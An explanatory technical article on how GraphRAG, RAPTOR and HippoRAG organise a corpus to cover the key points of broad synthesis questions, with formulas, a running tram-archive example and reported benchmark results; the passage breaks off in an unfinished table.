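# How well GraphRAG, RAPTOR and HippoRAG cover the key points of synthesis questions

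## What is a synthesis question, and why does ordinary retrieval miss parts of its answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions from a collection of documents, or corpus. A search program fetches relevant passages, and a large language model writes an answer from them, so the model can use text that wasn't in its training data, such as a firm's internal records. RAG works well when the answer is in one or two passages, but it has more trouble when a full answer must combine a dozen separate points from as many documents. GraphRAG, RAPTOR and HippoRAG are designed to improve on ordinary RAG by adding summaries, a tree or a graph to the corpus.

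### How ordinary RAG picks its passages

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many collections are too large for any context window. For example, the RAG track at TREC, the yearly retrieval evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a corpus of 113 million passages, so a system has to choose which passages the model reads.

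The preparation is simple. A program cuts every document into chunks, usually of 100 to 1,200 tokens. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers standing for the text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. When a question arrives, the same model embeds the question, and the system compares the two embeddings, typically by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way). *SpectRAG* (2026) gives the usual rule, which in words is:

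retrieved set = the k chunks whose embeddings have the highest similarity to the question's embedding

The system puts these k chunks into a prompt with the question, and the answer model writes a reply. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GraphRAG, calls this conventional design "vector RAG".

With k = 10 and chunks of 300 tokens, the answer model receives 3,000 tokens of retrieved text. This limit, called the context budget, is often much smaller than the context window. Extra text costs money to process, and Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Relevance* that models lose information well before their advertised windows are full.

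### Four kinds of question

How well top-k retrieval works depends on where the answer lies. One good chunk is enough to answer a single-fact question, such as which region of France contains Mont St. Michel, an example from *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

A multi-hop question needs a chain of facts. Another example asks who founded the company Kjaer Weis and in which city that person was born. The system must find the founder's name before it can look up the birthplace, but two short passages may still be enough to answer the question.

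A synthesis question is one whose full answer combines points scattered across many passages or documents. For example, someone might ask why Kjaer Weis failed in a particular market. Xiang and colleagues list financial reports, competitor analyses, consumer trends and regulatory changes as the material for answering it. An answer that leaves out the regulatory changes can still read well and contain no false statements, so the omission is hard to notice.

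Aggregation is stricter. *Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design* (2026) defines it as collecting every entity in the corpus that satisfies a condition, as in "Which companies in this archive paid a regulatory fine?" Missing one company makes both the list and any count taken from it wrong.

Papers differ on where the borders between these kinds of question lie. *Experience as a Compass* (2026) classes a question about which scientists won a Nobel Prize and later led a university as multi-hop, since two conditions must hold, even though a complete answer is a list. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) says that multi-hop questions require linking a few documents in sequence, while corpus-level questions require gathering information from many documents in parallel. *WildGraphBench* (2026), a test set built from Wikipedia and the pages it cites, counts a question as multi-fact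 only if a language model finds that no single cited reference supports all the key facts. Its summary questions each draw on a whole section of an article.

Synthesis questions also vary widely in breadth. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a request about the societal impact of sports that touches on athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training. The organisers split it into nine sub-topics. Edge and colleagues consider even broader questions, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", for which every document is potentially relevant.

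### Key points, evidence recall and answer coverage

A single-fact answer is right or wrong. To score a synthesis answer, one needs a list of what it should have contained. Each item on that list is a key point: one separate piece of information that a complete answer should contain. Answer coverage is then a simple fraction:

answer coverage = key points stated in the answer / key points in a complete answer

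The lists come from an information retrieval practice more than twenty years old. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, trace it to the 2003 TREC question-answering track, where a key point was usually called a "nugget". A human assessor first read the relevant documents and listed the facts that a good answer should include, marking some as vital. The assessor then ticked off the facts that each system's answer contained, judging by meaning rather than wording. Pradeep and colleagues hand both steps to a language model, which lists at most 30 nuggets and labels each one "vital" or "okay" (good to have).

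Their running example is a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Automatic scoring of one machine-written answer against five sample nuggets gave these results.

| Key point | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | yes |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | no |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly |
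| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | yes |
| The trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partly |

The answer fully states two of these five points, so its coverage is 40%. For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues count only vital points and credit only full statements, which here gives 2/4, or 50%. Coverage also depends on the list of points, so a figure means little without its list. In a sample of five nuggets that NIST assessors had edited, the same answer matched only one, though that was the only vital one among them. Pradeep and colleagues found that automatic and human scoring ranked whole systems similarly, but that agreement on individual questions still needs to improve.

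How well an answer covers the key points depends partly on the text passed to the answer model. Evidence recall is the share of the needed evidence that is present in that text. Coverage does not exactly match evidence recall and can exceed it.

In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) scored retrieved passages and final answers against the same list of sub-questions. They used a language model to turn the content of human-written summaries of groups of news articles into sub-questions, and counted a sub-question as covered if a text answered it. They then gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters a set of passages that together answered every sub-question (100% evidence recall). The model's answers still left out much of this evidence, covering 64.6% of the sub-questions on one dataset and 61.8% on the other. The scoring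 explains only a little of this shortfall, because the human summaries scored 95.3% and 94.1%.

An answer can also state a key point that retrieval never found. With no passages, the same model covered 26.7% and 21.4% from what it had learned in training. A tester who looks only at the answer would therefore overrate the retrieval system.

Better evidence does not always improve the answer either. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) compared its own method of choosing ten documents with an ideal choice based on the reference labels. The ideal choice raised the share of key points in the retrieved text from 80% to 89%, but answer coverage was 25%, compared with 27% for the paper's own method, a difference well within chance. The answer model was small (7 billion parameters) and was told to write about twelve sentences, so the length limit may be part of the reason.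 Neither this result nor the Llama one can be assumed to hold for the strongest models of 2026.

Still, answers usually cover more key points when the retrieved documents do. Samuel and colleagues compared 15 retrieval set-ups on two text collections and found that coverage in the retrieved documents predicted coverage in the answer better than ordinary relevance scores did. The link was weaker in systems that search repeatedly and rewrite their own queries.

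### Twelve key points in thirty chunks

Retrieval alone can limit how many key points an answer covers. Suppose a city's archive holds council minutes, press reports and engineering papers, and someone asks why the city abandoned its tram project. A complete answer has 12 key points. For comparison, *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026), a suite of test collections, reports an average of about 14 per question for the TREC 2024 RAG collection. Thirty chunks in the archive each contain one of the 12 points, but the context budget allows only ten chunks.

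If the ten retrieved chunks each contain a different point, an answer that relies only on them can cover at most 10 of the 12 points, or 83%. But 23 of the 30 chunks repeat one of the five points that the press wrote about most, such as the cost overrun and the contractor's bankruptcy. Each of the other seven points, such as a survey that found unstable ground, appears in only one chunk. If the ten nearest chunks all come from those 23, the answer can cover at most 5 of the 12 points, or 42%. A better answer model cannot raise that limit, except by adding points from its own memory.

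The second outcome is more likely under top-k retrieval. Reports of the cost overrun share much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings lie close together and their similarities to the question are nearly equal, perhaps 0.82, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.80. The ground survey never mentions the cancellation and scores 0.64. Top-k retrieval scores each chunk independently, so the fourth report of the overrun keeps its 0.80 even though it adds nothing to the first three, and it takes a place that the survey could have filled. In this example, drawing ten of the thirty chunks at random would cover more points, between six and seven different ones on average.

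What the reader of the answer needs is a property of the whole set of chunks. Tu and colleagues write the goal this way: among all sets S of k documents, choose the one that maximises

f(S) = the number of key points that at least one document in S contains

A second copy of a point adds zero to f. If the system had a table of which document contains which point, it could repeatedly add the document with the most new points, and this greedy method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. At question time, the system has no such table, only a similarity score for each chunk. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that rescores the first hundred or so candidates, but *LANCER* (Ju, Landry and colleagues, 2026) observes that the common "pointwise" type also judges each document alone. Cutting documents into chunks makes the problem worse, because *AdaGReS* (2025) notes that densely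 cut chunks tend to come back as near-duplicates.

The same loss occurs in real collections, though its size varies. In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, a retriever trained for relevance covered 74% of the key points with ten documents, while a selector with access to the reference labels covered 86% with five. The gap is narrower than in the tram example, presumably because one real document often contains several points. Ju, Verberne and colleagues found a wider gap. An embedding retriever covered 52% and 43% of the sub-questions on their two datasets, while a well-chosen set with the same number of passages covered all of them. Some of that loss comes from irrelevant passages and some from repetition, and the figures do not separate the two.

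Better relevance ranking does not reliably improve coverage of key points. On a multilingual news collection in *CoverageBench*, a reranker barely changed the relevance score (from 0.819 to 0.821) but lowered the share of key points in the top 20 documents from 84% to 79%. However, it raised both measures on average across all seven collections.

In the tests by Ju, Verberne and colleagues, the obvious fix of penalising chunks that resemble those already chosen lowered the embedding retriever's coverage, from 52% to 43% on the first dataset and from 43% to 39% on the second. A chunk can differ from the others in wording and still add no new point. Training the retriever for coverage works better. *Search for Coverage* (Ju, Yang and Adriaanse, 2026) reports a gain of 10% over strong embedding retrievers. So ordinary retrieval can recover some of the points it misses without a new kind of index.

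Repetition does this damage only when it crowds out other material the answer needs. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) tested single-fact questions about fictional events, which the models could not answer from memory. Adding copies or paraphrases of a document that already supplied the answer made no significant difference. Adding documents of other genres that supported the same answer raised correctness by 17% to 47%. Varied documents therefore help even when the question asks for a single fact, and synthesis questions depend on them.

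### Organising the corpus before the question arrives

GraphRAG, RAPTOR and HippoRAG bring together, or at least connect, points that lie far apart in the documents before anyone asks a question. GraphRAG summarises groups of linked entities (people, places, organisations), RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries above the chunks, and HippoRAG connects passages through a graph of the entities they mention.

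In the tram archive, a summary written in advance could reduce the 23 repetitive chunks to a few sentences and also cover the ground survey. Retrieving that one summary would then supply several key points and leave room in the context budget for others. A link between the tram project and the ground survey could let the system retrieve the survey chunk despite its low similarity to the question.

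The drawback is that a language model has to process the whole corpus and select what to include in the summaries before any questions are available. If the summary omits the ground survey, a system that answers from summaries can't retrieve that point.

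## How do GraphRAG and RAPTOR answer from summaries written in advance?

To prepare their summaries, GraphRAG groups entities that the documents link to one another, while RAPTOR groups passages with similar embeddings.

### GraphRAG: from chunks to a graph

Edge and colleagues split their test corpora into 600-token chunks, with 100 tokens of overlap between neighbours. Longer chunks need fewer calls to the index model (the language model that builds the index), but the model finds less in them. On a sample of HotPotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token chunks. GraphRAG recovers some of the missing references by prompting the index model to answer yes or no to whether it found every entity. If the answer is no, the program sends another prompt stating that many entities are missing and requesting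 them. This makes larger chunks usable. The released software now uses 1,200-token chunks by default, according to a guide on the software documentation site Mintlify.

For each chunk, the index model lists the important entities, giving each a name, a type and a short description. It then lists the pairs of entities that are clearly related and describes each relationship. Edge and colleagues illustrate this with an invented news item. Shares in a chipmaker named NeoChip have surged in their first week on the NewTech Exchange, and analysts warn that other technology listings may go differently. Quantum Systems bought NeoChip in 2016. The firm makes low-power processors for wearable and connected devices. The model extracts three elements:

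- the entity NeoChip, a publicly traded maker of low-power processors
- the entity Quantum Systems, a former owner of NeoChip
- a relationship between them: Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until the listing

The index model can also extract claims, which are factual statements about an entity, such as dates and events. It extracts three from the NeoChip item: that the company's share price surged, that the company listed its shares, and that a buyer acquired it in 2016 and owned it for years afterward.

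GraphRAG writes its summaries from these elements, not from the chunks, so any fact the model fails to extract cannot reach them. In the illustration, the analysts' warning appears in no entity, relationship or claim. The surge in the share price appears only among the claims, and Microsoft's documentation page *Indexing Dataflow* lists claim extraction as optional and off by default because it usually needs prompt tuning to be useful. With claim extraction off, an answer about how investors received recent technology listings could therefore miss both points. The example is made up, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

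The same company can appear in many chunks, so the program next merges the extracted entities and relationships into one graph. In the paper's experiments, two entities become one node only if their names match exactly. The index model then condenses all of a node's descriptions into one. Repeated relationships become a single edge, weighted by the number of repeats.

If a firm is called "NeoChip" in one article and "NC" in another, exact matching creates two nodes for it, each holding part of the information. Edge and colleagues argue that this usually does little harm, because duplicates are typically grouped together in the next step and so covered by the same summary. That is plausible when the two nodes share neighbours, as these might through Quantum Systems. Exact matching can also merge two different things that share a name. The released software reduces that risk by merging only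 nodes that match in both name and type.

### Communities and their summaries

GraphRAG then looks for communities, groups of entities with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. It uses the Leiden algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to raise a score such as modularity. For a given division of the graph, the standard definition of modularity is:

Q = sum over all communities c of [ L(c)/m − (d(c)/2m)² ]

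m is the total number of edges, L(c) is the number of edges inside community c, and d(c) is the sum of its nodes' degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges). The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the community by chance. For example, two triangles of entities joined by a single edge have seven edges in all. Treating each triangle as a community gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Putting all six entities in one community gives 0, so the algorithm separates the triangles.

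GraphRAG repeats the search inside each community until none can be split further. This produces a hierarchy in which each entity belongs to exactly one community at every level. In the released software, the smallest communities contain at most ten entities by default, according to Mintlify's *Community Detection*. From podcast transcripts totaling about a million tokens, Edge and colleagues obtained 8,564 entities, grouped into 34 communities at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest of the four levels they used.

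The index model writes a summary of every community at every level. For a community at the bottom of the hierarchy (a leaf community), the program sorts the edges by combined degree, which is the total number of links held by the two entities an edge connects. Starting with the highest-scoring edge, it adds the descriptions of both entities, the description of the edge and any related claims to the model's context window until it reaches the token limit, which was about 8,000 in the paper. If NeoChip has 12 links, Quantum Systems has 5 and a small supplier has 1, the edge between NeoChip and Quantum Systems scores 17 and is added before the edge between NeoChip and the supplier, which scores 13.

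This order favours whatever the corpus mentions most. In the tram archive described earlier, a link between the surveying firm and the unstable ground it found would join two entities that hardly any other document mentions, so it would be added near the end. A community of ten entities should usually fit within 8,000 tokens, in which case the order leaves nothing out.

Higher-level communities have more text to fit in the window. If all of a community's descriptions fit, the program proceeds as before. Otherwise it replaces descriptions with the summaries it already has, one sub-community at a time, until everything fits. It starts with the sub-community whose descriptions are longest, so the largest loses detail first. For example, three sub-communities might have descriptions of 6,000, 4,000 and 1,500 tokens, or 11,500 in all. Replacing the first set with a 600-token summary brings the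 total down to 6,100, and the other two go in unabridged.

The paper's prompt has the model write the summary as a report with a title, an overview, a rating of the community's "impact severity" from 0 to 10, and five to ten key findings with explanations. The report should also cover the entities' legal compliance, technical capabilities and reputation. These topics suit an intelligence analyst, and a user with other questions may do better with a different prompt.

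In the podcast index, the 34 top-level summaries average about 780 tokens and represent about 250 entities each, or roughly three tokens per entity. The lowest-level summaries average about 570 tokens for six or seven entities. A top-level summary can name a theme and a few leading figures, but it has no room for most of the specific facts at the levels below.

### Global search and local search

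Global search is the mode that Edge and colleagues designed for broad questions. The user or developer first picks a level of the hierarchy, and the system then works through four steps:

1. It shuffles all the community summaries at that level and packs them into batches of a set size.
2. The answer model reads each batch separately and writes a partial answer, together with a score from 0 to 100 for how helpful that answer is.
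3. The program discards partial answers with a score of 0 and sorts the rest from most to least helpful.
4. It adds them in that order to a new context window until the window is full, and the answer model writes the final answer from what is there.

In this method, called map-reduce, the model processes many pieces in parallel (map) and then combines the results (reduce). Shuffling the summaries spreads the relevant ones over many batches, so the model does not have to attend to all of them in one crowded window. With batches of about 8,000 tokens, the podcast corpus needs at least four calls at the top level and more than 90 at the lowest.

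The last step can drop key points. Suppose four partial answers score 85, 70, 40 and 0, and the first three are 3,000, 3,000 and 2,500 tokens long. The program discards the one that scored 0 and puts the first two in the window. It leaves out the third, which would bring the total to 8,500 tokens and exceed the limit. If only that third partial answer mentions the ground survey under the tram route, the final answer will omit it. Scoring whole partial answers makes this more likely, because an answer with one vital point and little else can earn a low score. In the released software, according to Microsoft's *Global Search*, each batch instead produces a list of points, each with its own importance rating, and the most important points from all batches go forward.

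Global search should help with broad questions because, unlike vector RAG, it doesn't rely on the question resembling the text that answers it. A request for the top five themes in a dataset doesn't resemble any particular passage, and Microsoft's documentation notes that nothing in such a query directs a vector search to the right information. In global search, every entity in the graph belongs to a community at the chosen level, and a model reads every community's summary alongside the question. Microsoft's *GraphRAG* release announcement says the approach "retains all relevant content from the global data context", but this is too strong because the extraction, the summaries and the final context window can each leave something out.

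According to the same documentation, lower-level summaries give more thorough answers but take more time and computing. The paper's prompts let the model add relevant general knowledge, so some points in a GraphRAG answer may come from the model's training rather than the corpus. The released software turns this off by default.

Local search handles questions about particular things, such as "What are the healing properties of chamomile?", an example from Microsoft's *Local Search*. The system compares the question's embedding with those of the entity descriptions and uses the nearest entities as entry points into the graph. From there it collects linked entities, relationships, claims, community summaries and the source chunks that mention the chosen entities. It ranks this material, cuts it to fit one context window and writes the answer in a single model call.

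*In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the released methods and describes the ranking in more detail. A chunk gets a point for each selected relationship whose two entities both appear in it, and the chunks with the most points go to the answer model. For a question about who owned NeoChip before its listing, this ranking would probably select the original news item, because the item mentions both NeoChip and Quantum Systems.

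Local search can thus show the answer model the original wording, including details that never made it into the graph, while global search shows it only summaries. But local search starts from a few entities near the question and can fill only one context window, so, like vector RAG, it has difficulty with answers scattered across many subjects. The 2024 paper does not evaluate local search and mentions retrieval by matching questions to the graph only as future work. A test of "GraphRAG" may therefore be a test of either local or global search, which are rather different systems.

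### How RAPTOR builds its tree

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to retrieve text at several levels of detail. The method needs no entities or relationships.

RAPTOR cuts the corpus into chunks of up to 100 tokens and moves any sentence that would cross that limit entirely into the next chunk. SBERT, an embedding model, turns each chunk into an embedding. These chunks are the leaves of the tree.

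RAPTOR next groups leaves on the same subject, wherever they appear in the text. Distances between embeddings become less informative when each embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so RAPTOR first reduces the number of dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. RAPTOR varies how many neighbours UMAP considers for each point, to find broad groups first and then smaller clusters inside each group.

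The clustering uses a Gaussian mixture model. This model treats the embeddings as draws from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and the probability density at a point x is:

P(x) = sum over clusters j of π(j) × N(x; μ(j), C(j))

The weight π(j) is cluster j's share of the chunks, and N is a normal distribution with centre μ(j) and spread C(j). By Bayes' rule, the probability that chunk x belongs to cluster j is π(j) × N(x; μ(j), C(j)) / P(x). A chunk about both the tram's cost overrun and its unstable ground might have a probability of 0.6 for a cluster on finance and 0.4 for one on geology. RAPTOR allows a chunk to join more than one cluster, so this one can contribute to two summaries. GraphRAG's communities do not overlap in this way.

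Nobody has to set the number of clusters by hand. RAPTOR compares candidate numbers with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and keeps the one with the lowest value:

BIC = p × ln(N) − 2 × ln(L)

N is the number of chunks, p is the number of parameters in the model, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. More clusters always fit better, but each adds parameters. In ten dimensions, for example, an extra cluster with its own full covariance matrix adds 66 parameters, so with 1,000 chunks it must raise ln(L) by about 228 to be worth keeping.

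A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original experiments, then summarises each cluster, prompted to include "as many key details as possible". If a cluster is too long for the model to read at once, the program first splits it into smaller clusters. The program then embeds the summaries, clusters them and summarises the new clusters, repeating these steps until too few summaries remain to group.

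The average RAPTOR summary was 131 tokens long and covered 6.7 nodes of about 86 tokens each. Sarthi and colleagues put the average reduction in length at 72%. They checked 150 summaries by hand and found that 4% contained something the underlying text did not support, usually a minor addition. They found no sign that these errors spread to higher layers or affected the answers.

RAPTOR's design has trouble with large inputs. *Realize What Matters* (2026) used RAPTOR as a baseline on tasks where 100-token leaves would have produced about 10,000 leaves per example and thousands of summary calls, so it enlarged the leaves to about 2,000 tokens and the summaries from 100 to 400 tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that the Gaussian mixture did not finish within two days on their three largest question-answering corpora, which have 3.3 to 13.5 million tokens each. They replaced it with k-means,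 a simpler method that puts each chunk in exactly one cluster, and report comparable or better results. Overlapping clusters may therefore matter less than the original design suggests. Because of changes like these, published figures for RAPTOR can come from quite different trees.

### Two ways to search the tree

Tree traversal first compares the question's embedding with the top-layer summaries and keeps the k nearest. It then keeps the k nearest among all those nodes' children, and repeats this step down to the leaves. The answer model receives the selected nodes from every layer.

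The collapsed tree method pools the leaves and summaries from every layer, then takes the nodes nearest to the question until it reaches a token limit. Sarthi and colleagues set this limit at 2,000 tokens, or about 20 nodes, but lowered it to 400 tokens for a small answer model with a 512-token input limit.

The RAPTOR paper compares tree traversal with the collapsed tree on 20 documents from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers in language processing. The collapsed tree did better throughout, and the paper uses it for all its main results. It attributes the difference to flexibility. Tree traversal returns the same share of general and specific text for every question, whereas the collapsed tree can return mostly leaves for a question about a detail and mostly summaries for a question about a theme. Traversal can also miss relevant text. If a top-layer summary omits the ground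 survey, a search for the survey may skip that branch and never reach the leaf that contains it. The collapsed tree can still retrieve that leaf based on the leaf's own similarity to the question.

RAPTOR should help with broad questions because its summaries take up less context than the passages they cover and may also state something that no single passage does. In one example from the paper, RAPTOR was asked for the central theme of a short story about an aspiring writer. It retrieved an upper-level summary with a sentence on "the power of human connection", a theme that nobody in the story states outright.

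In another example, the question was how Cinderella finds her happy ending, and the source was a 1,500-word version of the story. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), an ordinary embedding retriever, returned passages about the ball, the slippers and the eleven o'clock deadline. GPT-4 replied that it could not tell from them how the story ends. RAPTOR's summaries included the search for the slipper's owner, and GPT-4 answered correctly. These are selected examples, which show RAPTOR at its best.

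The collapsed tree still has the repetition problem described earlier. It can select a summary along with the chunks beneath it, or a parent summary along with its child. If the corpus has 23 chunks on cost overruns, the tree probably also has a summary or two about them, and all of these will lie close to a question about why the tram failed.

### What RAPTOR's 2024 experiments measured

Sarthi and colleagues tested RAPTOR on three sets of questions, each about a single long document. NarrativeQA has questions about whole books and film scripts, QASPER has about 5,000 questions on 1,585 papers, and QuALITY has multiple-choice questions on texts averaging about 5,000 tokens. The most informative comparison is between results with and without RAPTOR's tree, using the same retriever and answer model. The retrievers were SBERT, DPR and BM25, which ranks text by matching words. The answer model,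 UnifiedQA with 3 billion parameters, received 400 tokens of retrieved text, about as much as four full leaves of the tree.

| Retriever | QuALITY, accuracy without → with tree | QASPER, F1 without → with tree | NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L without → with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 54.9 → 56.6 | 36.2 → 36.7 | 29.3 → 30.9 |
| BM25 | 49.9 → 52.1 | 26.5 → 27.0 | 23.5 → 27.9 |
| DPR | 53.1 → 54.7 | 31.7 → 32.2 | 29.6 → 30.9 |

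F1 and ROUGE-L measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. RAPTOR's tree improved all nine results, but most gains were small: about half a point on QASPER, about two points on QuALITY, and 1.4 to 4.4 points on NarrativeQA.

The paper's headline gains are larger because the systems it compares differ in more than the tree. On QASPER with UnifiedQA, RAPTOR scored 36.6 and DPR 32.1, a lead of 4.5 points. But RAPTOR used SBERT embeddings, and SBERT alone scored 36.2, so nearly all of the lead comes from the better embedding model. With GPT-4 as the answer model, RAPTOR scored 55.7 on QASPER, against 53.0 for DPR and 50.2 for BM25, and these leads may also come partly from the embedding model.

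On QuALITY, RAPTOR with GPT-4 scored 82.6%, compared with a previous best of 62.3%. This often-repeated 20-point gain combines the effects of the tree and GPT-4, because the earlier system used a far smaller model. When both RAPTOR and DPR used GPT-3 to answer, RAPTOR led by 2.0 points (62.4% to 60.4%).

The share of retrieved nodes that came from summary layers ranged from 18.5% to 57%, depending on the dataset and the retriever. With SBERT it was 37% on NarrativeQA, 24% on QuALITY and 18% on QASPER. Summaries are longer than leaves, so their share of the text would be somewhat higher, roughly 47% on NarrativeQA if the retrieved nodes were of average length. The answer model received the highest share of summaries when the questions concerned whole books, but leaves still supplied the larger part in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and retriever.

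It is less certain whether the summaries helped. Sarthi and colleagues compared searching only the leaves with searching the full tree on five QuALITY stories. The full tree won on three stories, by 10 to 17 points, and lost on two, by 5 and 12 points. The percentages are consistent with 17 to 19 questions per story, so one question moves a score by more than 5 points. A larger test compared RAPTOR's tree, which clusters chunks by meaning, with a simpler tree that summarises neighbouring chunks in groups of seven. RAPTOR's tree scored 56.6% on QuALITY and the simpler tree scored 55.8%, so the two were close, at least on texts of this length.

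Two re-tests from late 2026 gave less favorable results for the summaries. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) rebuilt RAPTOR on 20 QuALITY texts with 369 questions, using GPT-4o mini as the answer model. With 2,000 tokens of retrieved text, accuracy was 80.8% with summaries written by GPT-4o mini and 81.0% with summaries made by a fixed rule, without a language model. Summaries written by GPT-4o raised accuracy to 84.3%, but the paper's own tree, which uses no summaries from a language model, still scored 1.1 points higher.

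*Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) built a RAPTOR tree over five books, with 4,350 leaves and 151 summaries, and asked 113 questions. A retrieval counted as correct if it found the right chapter. But a summary high in the tree sits above many chapters, so crediting it with all of them makes success nearly automatic. When the study credited each summary only with its dominant chapter, RAPTOR's lead in accuracy over ordinary retrieval was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). Measuring evidence recall on a summary tree can run into the same problem, because a summary that sits above a chunk does not necessarily contain the chunk's key point.

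None of these experiments measured how many key points an answer covered. A reader can often choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question with only part of the evidence, and overlap with a short reference answer measures matching words. The experiments also used single documents, whereas the synthesis questions discussed here usually draw on many. The 2024 results therefore show that a summary tree modestly improves question answering on long texts, but not whether it brings more key points into a long answer.

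### Every summary, or only the nearest ones

The two systems differ most in how the question's wording affects what the model reads. Zhou and colleagues describe global search as retrieving all communities at or below a chosen layer, and RAPTOR as running a vector search over the nodes of its tree. The wording therefore determines everything the answer model reads in RAPTOR but has no influence on which summaries a model reads in global search.

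Suppose someone asks why the city abandoned the tram, and both indexes hold a summary that mentions the ground survey in a passage mostly about soil and drainage. RAPTOR leaves the summary out because its embedding is less similar to the question's than those of 20 nodes about budgets and contractors. GraphRAG's global search puts the summary in a batch regardless of similarity and gives it to a language model along with the question. The model can identify unstable ground as a reason to abandon a tram line, even though the summary never mentions the cancellation. The final answer may still omit the point if the partial answer containing it scores poorly or the final context window fills up before that partial answer is added.

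Reading every summary is expensive, so Microsoft has since added a selective search, described in its *GraphRAG* post on dynamic community selection. The search starts at the top of the hierarchy, where a cheap language model rates each summary for relevance to the question. If a summary is rated irrelevant, the program drops it and everything beneath it. On a collection of AP news articles, this cut the number of summaries in the map step from about 1,500 to an average of 470, and a language-model judge found no significant difference in answer quality over 50 broad questions. The selection relies on a model's judgement of relevance rather than on similarity between embeddings, but it shares the weakness of RAPTOR's tree traversal. If the top summary leaves out the ground survey, the model may reject the whole branch, including a lower summary that mentions the survey.

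## How does HippoRAG find passages through a graph of entities?

Like GraphRAG, HippoRAG uses a language model to build a graph of entities before any question arrives, but it doesn't write summaries. It uses the graph only to choose source passages, which the answer model then receives in their original wording. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) takes the method's name from the hippocampus, which, according to one theory of human memory, holds an index of links between memories while the neocortex stores the memories themselves.

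### Triples, synonym edges and a table of mentions

The graph consists of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The index model first lists the named entities in a passage. It then receives a second prompt containing the passage and that list, and extracts triples, which may also contain ordinary noun phrases such as "footballer".

One example in the paper uses two short encyclopedia passages. The first is about a Portuguese footballer known as Alhandra and produces the triple (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira). The second describes his birthplace and produces the triple (Vila Franca de Xira, is a municipality in, Lisbon District). Both triples contain Vila Franca de Xira, so the graph connects the passages even though the second never mentions the footballer.

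Subjects and objects become nodes, and relations become edges between them. HippoRAG then compares the nodes' names using an embedding model and adds a synonym edge between any two whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. This can connect "NeoChip" with "NeoChip Inc.", which GraphRAG's exact matching would leave as separate nodes. HippoRAG also keeps a table of how often each node's phrase appears in each passage.

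For a corpus of 11,656 passages, HippoRAG's index had 91,729 nodes, 107,448 distinct triples and up to 191,636 synonym edges, depending on the embedding model. New documents only add nodes and edges, whereas in GraphRAG and RAPTOR they can make existing summaries out of date.

### From the question to a ranking of passages

HippoRAG answers a question in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the named entities from the question.
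2. The embedding model links each name to the node with the most similar name. These are the query nodes.
3. The program gives every query node the same starting weight and multiplies it by the node's specificity.
4. Personalized PageRank spreads this weight through the graph, giving every node a score.
5. The program adds up the scores of the nodes that each passage mentions, counting repeated mentions. The top passages, five in the paper's experiments, go to the answer model.

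Specificity favours rare names over common ones:

specificity of node i = 1 / number of passages from which the index model extracted node i

PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, scores a node by how often an endless random walk along the edges visits it. In the personalized version, the walk keeps jumping back to chosen starting nodes, so nodes near them score highest. Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, gives the general formula. For a graph whose edges all have equal weight and run both ways, it becomes:

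score(v) = (1 − d) × r(v) + d × sum over neighbours u of v of [ score(u) / degree(u) ]

Here r(v) is the probability that a restart lands on node v, and d is the probability of following an edge. The program applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues set d to 0.5, so at each step the walk is equally likely to restart or continue. It follows three or more edges between restarts only one time in eight, which keeps most of the total score close to the query nodes.

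The walk contributes a lot to the results. In the paper's tests on three sets of multi-hop questions, the top five passages included 72.9% of the needed passages on average, but only 56.2% when the program scored passages by the query nodes alone. Removing either specificity or the synonym edges lowered the full method's average by only about two points.

### A worked example with five entities

Suppose the tram archive contains these three passages, each mentioning its entities once:

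| Passage | Triples |
|---|---|
| Route plan | (Brandt, will build, Northside tram), (Northside tram, runs under, Castle Hill) |
| Ground survey | (Castle Hill, has, unstable ground) |
| Company profile | (Brandt, built, Harbour Bridge) |

The five entities form a chain: unstable ground, Castle Hill, Northside tram, Brandt, Harbour Bridge. Someone asks, "Why did the city never build the Northside tram under Castle Hill?" The language model extracts "Northside tram" and "Castle Hill", and both match nodes exactly. The tram appears in one passage and Castle Hill in two, so their specificities are 1 and 1/2. Dividing each by their sum gives restart probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

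| Entity | Restart probability | Score after convergence |
|---|---|---|
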